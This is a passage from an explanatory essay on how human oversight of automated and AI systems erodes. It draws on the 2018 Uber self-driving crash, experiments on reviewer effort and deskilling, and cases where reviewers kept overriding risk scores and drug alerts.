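Requiring a reason for every acceptance as well would bring the effort of accepting closer to that of rejecting, but it would be impractical here. Sixty reasons at three minutes each would take three hours, and the caseworker has two. She would probably paste in the same sentence every time. The organisation might do better to ask her to explain a random tenth of her acceptances, without telling her which ones until she has decided. That would add about five explanations, or 15 minutes, to the 36 minutes she spends on rejections.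 She would have 69 minutes left for reading, so the organisation would have to give her fewer cases or accept that she reads each one more quickly.

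## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 test-car crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, had been looking down. An automated car keeps going when its safety driver stops watching the road, whereas a recommendation from IPIC has no effect if the Home Office caseworker ignores it.

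The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and video and the operator's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second and examines how Uber supervised its operators.

### What Uber left to the operator

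Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system, which did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped. The system was still in development, so Uber relied on an operator to catch its mistakes. She had to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She could take control immediately by steering, braking or accelerating.

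The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that their radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Uber's system could brake by itself, but only up to a limit of about three-quarters of the car's maximum braking on that road. If it detected an emergency that called for harder braking, it waited one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If braking within the limit could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften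 an impact.

The operator was therefore the only safeguard against hazards that the system recognised too late. In those cases, her first warning would come after the system had calculated that the car could not stop in time.

### From two operators to one

When the operator joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat alongside with a laptop and took notes for the engineers on anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. Uber said a new tablet on the dashboard had made note-taking simpler, and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two safety drivers.

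The change removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet. The NTSB adds that a second operator reminds the first of her responsibilities. That reminder may have mattered most, because a colleague busy with a laptop could also have missed Herzberg, but few people would stream a television show at the wheel with a colleague beside them.

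The operator also had little reason to expect trouble. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's records for the previous 18 months listed 37 other crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Operators routinely encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks, but if the car handled most of them correctly, each encounter would have been further evidence that operators didn't need to intervene.

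Before setting off on the night of the crash, the operator took her phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car travelling at 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. It happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

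The driver told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no such activity. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the NTSB relied on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

For about a third of the journey, then, the car had de facto autonomy. This fits oversight drift better than Cigna's batch denials do, because Uber never decided to let cars drive unwatched. It did choose to use one operator per car, but its rules forbade phone use. However, nobody knows whether the operator's supervision had become worse over time. She may have used her phone since her first solo trip or only started that week.

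### The last six seconds

The operator looked down for the last time about six seconds before the impact. The times below come from the car's data and the video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
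| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Steers left |

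The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. From there, an attentive operator could have seen her under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. When the operator looked up, the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and would have needed about 66 feet to stop, even if the operator had braked at that instant.

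Even an attentive operator might have hesitated. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and an operator who had seen the car handle other pedestrians might have waited to see whether it would handle this one. A two-second wait would have been too long. Still, Uber had trained its operators with dummies that moved into the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

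Alerting the operator as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have been of limited help, because she would have had only 1.2 seconds to respond. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging.

The safety driver clearly met three of the five conditions for a usable override, since she had the skill, the authority and working controls. She could have got the information she needed by looking through the windscreen. But she had enough time to act only if she was already watching the road, so Uber's arrangement worked only for an operator who stayed attentive through hours in which almost nothing happened.

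### Video that nobody watched

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator. The company told the NTSB that managers checked the video at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched video of this operator before the crash. No colleague had reported her. She had received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could assess without seeing her drive.

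Uber regularly reviewed video from its road-facing cameras because its engineers needed it to develop the driving system. The company therefore had people and routines for reviewing video, but mostly used them to study the car rather than the safety driver.

Uber's managers made few checks, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* describes any physical use of a phone while operating a test car as grounds for dismissal. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was.

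Regular checks would have taken little time. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching five minutes of video per operator each week would have taken 1,270 minutes, or about 80 minutes per supervisor. The operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, so a supervisor watching almost any five minutes of similar video would have had questions.

The video alone might not have shown a supervisor what the operator was looking at. It would have shown her looking down towards a console where Uber had installed a tablet that she was supposed to use. Uber had both the video and the tablet's records, but the supervisor would have had to compare them, as the investigators later did, to rule out the tablet.

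Watching the video might not have prevented the crash, since this operator's earlier trips may have been blameless and a check the following week would have come too late to save Herzberg. Regular checks work mainly by changing what operators do afterwards. A driver who knows that someone will watch part of her shift has a reason to leave her phone in her bag, but drivers soon stop noticing a camera if its footage rarely leads to a conversation.

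### What the investigators found and Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from a poor safety culture. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager for this testing. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

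Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and set up a separate safety department. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active and removed the one-second delay. According to Uber's own simulation, its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

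When an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Previously, nobody looked at the video unless someone already suspected the operator.

This is an improvement, but the camera only measures where the operator is looking, and an operator can look at the road while thinking about something else. The supervisors' reviews could also become a formality if the system sends many trivial reports. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the new monitoring begin to address the problem.

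### Who was responsible

The operator knew that Uber prohibited phone use. Uber had taught her the policy in her first week of training and put up posters about it near the drivers' lounge. She also took out the phone before she could have become bored with the trip. Most people would blame an ordinary driver who did the same.

But Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would stop watching. It had already caught 18 of them using phones, and research had long found that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation. Punishing this operator for using her phone does not fix that weakness, because she might also have missed Herzberg if she had put the phone away and let her mind wander for four seconds.

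Visual Expert, a website about human perception in accidents, called the NTSB's conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB accepted this research and still named the operator's failure as the probable cause. The criticism of the wording is fair, since many readers take "probable cause" to mean the person most at fault. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and it addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, governments and an association of vehicle administrators. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the actions of both the operator and the driving system as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

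In March 2019, prosecutors said they did not plan to charge Uber, but a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) opens her paper on "moral crumple zones" with this crash, though she had the idea before Herzberg's death. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. In her analogy, as EPIC summarises it, a person absorbs the moral and legal blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* explains that control has spread across many people and machines, while the law still tends to place blame on an individual.

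The outcome in court fits her idea well. The engineers who delayed the braking, the managers who removed the second operator and the supervisors who did not watch the video all contributed, but only the driver was convicted of a crime. The idea fits less well in that the driver had far more control than someone whose controls don't work, and she did not take all the blame. The NTSB criticised Uber publicly and in detail, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing.

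Moral crumple zones can also weaken prevention, because a company that can expect the law to blame the operator has less reason to find out whether operators can do the job. Video of operators may then be more useful for assigning fault after a crash than for preventing one. Nothing in the investigation suggests that Uber kept the video to assign fault, but investigators were the first to study this operator's footage closely.

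By 2026, robotaxi companies such as Waymo were carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff answer the cars' requests for guidance, but each car has to do its own emergency braking. Many private cars with driver assistance still depend on the driver to watch the road, and often use a camera to check that the driver is doing so.

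## Experiments on reviewers' effort and skill

Uber's safety driver knew how to stop the car but wasn't watching the road. The lender's replacement officers could study a file and still miss what was wrong with it. A reviewer's power to override a system can therefore stop being useful if the reviewer checks less or loses the skill to spot mistakes.

### When checking pays for the reviewer

A check benefits a reviewer only if the proposal is wrong, she catches the error, and missing it would have cost her something. If she weighs this benefit against the effort, she gains from checking when

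*e* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *s* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the reviewer's own loss from an error she misses, and *c* is the cost of checking, which is mostly her time.

Suppose a check costs a reviewer the equivalent of $10 and catches 90% of errors, and each missed error costs her $500 in lost bonus and embarrassment. If 5% of proposals are wrong, a check is worth $22.50 to her (0.05 × 0.9 × 500), which is more than it costs. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, a check is worth $4.50 to her, which is less than it costs. But a missed error costs her employer $5,000, so the same check is worth $45 to the employer. With these figures, the reviewer has no reason to check once the error rate is below about 2.2%, while the employer wants checks until it falls below about 0.22%.

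Better software can then lead to worse results. Out of 1,000 proposals, the old version gets 50 wrong and the reviewer catches 45, so five errors get through. The new version gets only ten wrong, but she has stopped checking, so all ten get through.

In practice, the reviewer has to estimate the software's error rate from the errors she finds. If she checks less, she finds fewer, and the software seems better than it is. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. Some of their accounts suggested that they hadn't noticed at the time that they were overseeing less. These self-reports support the idea but don't measure any decline in oversight.

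Reviewers can also use shortcuts that fall between a full check and none. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Suppose a shortcut like this costs the reviewer $1 and catches 30% of errors. At a 1% error rate it is worth $1.50 to her, so it is worth doing even though the full check isn't. She would still look at every case, but her catch rate would fall from 90% to 30%.

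### Recruiters with better and worse software

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a similar model in which a recruiter decides case by case whether to check the software's recommendation. If she counts the effort of checking as a tenth of the value of a correct decision, she checks only when the recommendation leaves her less than 90% sure. More accurate software leaves her in doubt less often, so she checks less, and her final decisions can get worse.

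To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, choosing whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without software. He randomly gave the others software that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them roughly how accurate it was. The results below are for the last 32 applications, because the first 12 were for practice. Each figure for recruiters with software is the average for those without it plus his estimate of the software's effect.

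| Software | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% software spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% software, but about as long as those with no software. Dell'Acqua describes the shorter time as falling asleep at the wheel, but it would be just as accurate to say that the weaker software made people work harder. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly between the groups.

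The evidence that better software led to worse decisions is weaker. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker software did better on a second score, which also accounted for their confidence, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that Dell'Acqua described the two tools in different words as well as different numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording may have influenced the recruiters.

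Collins also points out that the 85% software would have done better alone. It gets 85 of every 100 applications right, and the recruiters using it got about 74 right, so they must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. The checking model above doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a check never leads a reviewer to reject a correct proposal. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks, and for Dell'Acqua's task he is probably right. But recruiters in a real company can interview a candidate or ring a former employer to get information the software doesn't have.

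The behaviour of the recruiters whose software was always right is harder to explain. Dell'Acqua told them that it was correct more than 99% of the time, yet they spent nearly as long on each application as recruiters without software. They also rejected about 15% of its recommendations, wrongly each time. Perhaps they felt that a client who had hired them for an hour expected them to use their own judgement.

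These results come from comparing groups once, in a session of about an hour, so they can't show how a recruiter's effort changes over months. During the session, the extra time people spent on each application with the weaker software fell from about 12 seconds to about 8, but their accuracy hardly changed. By contrast, the testers who approved Claude Code's commands caught far fewer dangerous ones late in their sessions.

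### Explanations that discourage checking

Many organisations show reviewers the system's reasons along with its recommendation, hoping they will check the recommendation better. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a field experiment on this, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance. One group decided without AI, another saw an AI's recommendations, and a third saw the recommendations with a written rationale. According to a seminar announcement from UMass, 72 of the evaluators were experts, the innovations were entries in a global health competition, and the recommendations came from GPT-4.

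*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research. Recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than without AI. They were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, including ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking. In the checking model, a convincing explanation lowers the reviewer's estimate of the error rate without making the system more accurate.

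The experiment shows that explanations can increase deference, but it does not show whether deference grows over time, because it compared groups instead of tracking evaluators. An expert panel can also be wrong about which early ideas are promising.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports another large experiment, in which adding explanations to a prediction made no meaningful difference to accuracy, however persuasive the explanations were. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations made it harder for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Both experiments cast doubt on explanations as a safeguard, although the evidence that explanations do harm is less consistent than the evidence that they don't help.

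Explanations can still help if they make checking easier. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when using them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a good reason to scrutinise the output. If the lender's software flagged that an applicant's stated income didn't match his March payslip, an officer could check that in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about his overall risk would give her nothing specific to check.

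### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on whether people lose skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Studies of colonoscopy show how well doctors find polyps without the software, although doctors who use it aren't approving a decision it has made.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

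This longitudinal result compares detection before and after a change, but nobody assigned the periods at random. The time of year, the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after adjusting for several factors, but adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. An experienced doctor is unlikely to forget in three months what a polyp looks like. She might instead get used to the software pointing polyps out and search less actively when it is off. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such software, and suggests that the effect may disappear once the software is gone.

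Pedersen and colleagues' own longitudinal trial in Norway is consistent with this. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last phases did not differ significantly. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

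The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted detection fell. Reviewers of a supervised decision system are usually in the same position, since they have to disagree with a system they work with every day. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not measurably improve with the software, so they may never have relied on it. Their confidence interval also includes a real fall, from 28% to roughly 23%.

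Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. However, doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Programmers who learn with an assistant

A reviewer may also never have acquired a skill, like the officers who learned lending from the tool. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The programmers who used the assistant were also not significantly faster at the tasks.

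The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who left all the coding to it took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are very small, and because participants chose their own approach, those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better programmers.

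Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, their experiment is good evidence that using it caused people to learn less. But they compared the groups only once, after a session of about an hour. They measured how well people learned a new skill rather than whether they lost an existing one, and those who used the assistant might have caught up with a few more days of practice. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with coding agents, which require people to write fewer questions, but they did not test one.

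Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, although over half reported at least seven years of coding experience. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so seniority did not seem to protect people learning an unfamiliar tool.

An employer might respond by asking staff to do some work without AI, but this may not be enough. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

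We don't yet know whether AI is eroding skills across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure what people learn, while large datasets mainly show how they use AI. It reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But exams differ from assignments in format, stakes and timing, so AI may not explain the difference.

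### How reliance builds up

Reviewers who check less could gradually lose the ability to check. Spatola says that in his own research, people relied on AI more over time when it gave them direct answers instead of supporting their own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. This is more relevant to oversight drift than a single comparison between groups, because the reliance developed before people missed the errors. However, Spatola summarises the work in an opinion article that does not give sample sizes or how long people used the system. People could also have missed the errors because they made less effort, rather than because they had lost skill.

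One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* did describe losing skill: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

If skill does fade, the checking model predicts that reviewers who stop checking will be hard to restart. Suppose a reviewer stops when the software's error rate falls to 1%, and a few years later the rate rises back to 5%. If she can still catch 90% of errors, a check is again worth $22.50 to her, more than the $10 it costs her, so she has a reason to resume. But if lack of practice has reduced her chance of catching an error to 30%, a check is worth only $7.50, and she does not. This sequence is only a prediction, because the colonoscopy studies did not measure how hard doctors looked, and Shen and Tamkin's sessions were too short for skills to fade. If it is right, then even if her employer noticed the higher error rate and ordered her to check every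 case, she would still miss seven errors in ten until she had relearned the work.

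## Reviewers who kept disagreeing with the machine

Staff who screen calls to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a software risk score for more than a year and kept disagreeing with it, more often when the score was wrong. Judges in Kentucky also kept departing from their software's recommendations, and doctors in many hospitals dismiss most of the drug warnings on their screens. It is much less clear that their disagreement helped.

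### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. The screener sees one number from 1 to 20, based on the child at highest risk. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor agrees.

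Some of the scores were wrong. The software looked up the family's records when the call came in, and a fault made some of these lookups return zero, so the calculation could miss part of a family's history. Showing screeners false scores on purpose would be unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as an accidental experiment. They recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the score on the screen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

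The screeners' decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score was too low and to about 30% of the others. The investigators then accepted more than half of the families in the too-low group for services, compared with 15% of the rest. This second result matters because the corrected score is only the model's estimate, and a screener who agrees with it could still be wrong about the child.

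Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They sent an investigator in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and in 57% of those wrongly given that label. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones (about 32% if, for example, a fifth of the labels were wrong). Screeners had some ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones, but they accepted most of the wrong ones. Rejecting a correct label isn't necessarily a mistake, since the screener also has to consider what the caller said and whether the county visited the family recently.

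The difference may arise because an input wrongly set to zero usually hides information that a screener can find by opening the records. To spot a score that is too high, she has to notice that nothing in the file justifies it. But reviewers elsewhere have caught errors in the opposite direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient.

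The recalculated scores relied on some records that had changed since the call, for instance because someone else had become the suspected perpetrator. An investigation can cause such changes, so the original scores could wrongly appear too low in the cases that screeners chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

It is also unclear how much the screeners relied on the displayed score. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the cases with a corrected placement score of 18 or more, up from 58% before it, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed around 45%. This suggests that the tool changed their decisions. Yet they investigated these high-risk cases about equally often whether the displayed score was high or far too low. Perhaps the tool raised the rate by making screeners pay more attention to family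 history in general, rather than through the score itself. Very low displayed scores were also rare in these cases, so that part of the comparison may be imprecise.

Later research supports the view that the overrides were useful, but also suggests that screeners may have kept reading the file because they distrusted a tool they poorly understood. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises two studies of the Allegheny tool. One found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. The other found that screeners knew little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and played a kind of game together to learn how it behaved.

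### A trial that measured harm to children

The Allegheny data don't show whether the screeners' decisions made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured this in a randomised trial in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. They did not have to look at it or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

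Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The reduction did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring children. The teams' notes suggest that, with the score, they talked more about matters it did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The score may have saved them from having to piece together the family's history, leaving more attention for the new allegation. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

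Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the software would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the county could not legally or practically let the software decide, so it depends on statistical modelling. The tool's lead developer supported the trial, which is a reason for some caution. But Grimon and Mills registered the experiment in advance and measured injuries from hospital records rather than the agency's own files.

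The teams treated the score as one piece of evidence about a family, which seems to have been a good way to use it. A manager who judged the tool by how often staff followed it might still have considered it a failure.

### Judges who returned to old habits

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessments mandatory in 2011. A tool scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require bail. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of this initial effect had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways".

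This is drift in the opposite direction from the loan team's. The state kept the assessment, but it influenced judges' decisions less and less. A monitoring programme designed to catch rubber-stamping would miss this, or even count it as a success, because judges seem to exercise more independent judgement when they follow the score less often.

The fading effect doesn't show that the judges were wrong, since they may have had information about defendants that the tool lacked. However, other evidence suggests that judges don't use their discretion only to correct errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, by contrast,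 De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow the tool worsened existing racial disparities.

Judges can also use a score to justify a decision they prefer for other reasons. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites the score when it supports detention and ignores it otherwise is making the decision herself, but anyone who reads only the decisions in which she cites it might think the software influenced her heavily.

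Fear of blame could explain why Kentucky's judges moved back towards bail. Like the probation officer who leaves a high score alone, a judge is more likely to face questions about a release than about an unnecessary detention. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the judges' incentives.

### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another one the patient takes, hospital prescribing software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication warnings can rise above 90%. It adds that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors overlook warnings that could prevent harm.

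Overriding a warning is the quickest way for a doctor to continue, just as clicking "yes" was for Claude Code users. A high override rate can therefore result from the same fatigue as a high approval rate.

An override may not mean that the doctor disagreed. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020, or 92%. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended, and for another 27% it was that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended. In about 60% of overrides, doctors said they were following the software's advice. Some may have meant it, while others may have picked whichever reason let them continue.

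Doctors also have good reasons to ignore many warnings. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes high override rates to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies between drug databases. Telling doctors to pay more attention would not fix these faults in the warnings.

Doctors may override more specific warnings less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them break down NSAIDs, common painkillers such as ibuprofen, more slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 30% of the warnings about the slowest group and 39% of those about the intermediate group.

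Whether the patient had a record of taking an NSAID before made a much bigger difference. Doctors overrode 60% of warnings for patients with such a record (845 of 1,412) and 4% for patients without one (37 of 949, found by subtraction). This suggests that doctors were considering the patient, because dismissing every warning out of habit would produce similar rates in both groups. It doesn't prove that the overrides were right, since a patient who has tolerated an NSAID once can still be harmed by it later.

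### Adjustments that made predictions worse

People can also make a system less accurate by actively engaging with it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They chose whether to receive a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova randomly assigned 108 participants to submit that prediction unchanged and let the other 184 adjust it.

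Those who had to submit the prediction unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust the prediction raised that share by 7 percentage points, so keeping some control made people more willing to use an algorithm. Having this option also made them more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41). But their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4 (p = 0.04).

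These participants adjusted 63% of the predictions, even though the form was already filled in and they could have submitted it unchanged. But they adjusted predictions with large errors slightly less often than other predictions (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts.

This is not surprising, because the participants saw only the nine facts that the model had used. If a student did far better than her profile suggested, nothing in the profile would reveal it. Suppose a participant has no idea which way the prediction is wrong and moves it 10 percentiles up or down at random. If the prediction was 20 percentiles too high, the new error is 10 or 30, which averages 20. If it was only 4 too high, the new error is 6 or 14, which averages 10. Random adjustments therefore increase the average error only when the original error is smaller than the adjustment. The model's errors were often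 larger than the participants' adjustments, which may be why the overall loss was small.

The experiment is weaker evidence about experts, who might know something the model doesn't. It also gave participants no feedback on their accuracy, to match real use, where people often don't learn promptly whether a prediction was right. But an organisation that adds a review step and finds staff like the system more should not assume that its decisions have improved.

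### What made disagreement useful

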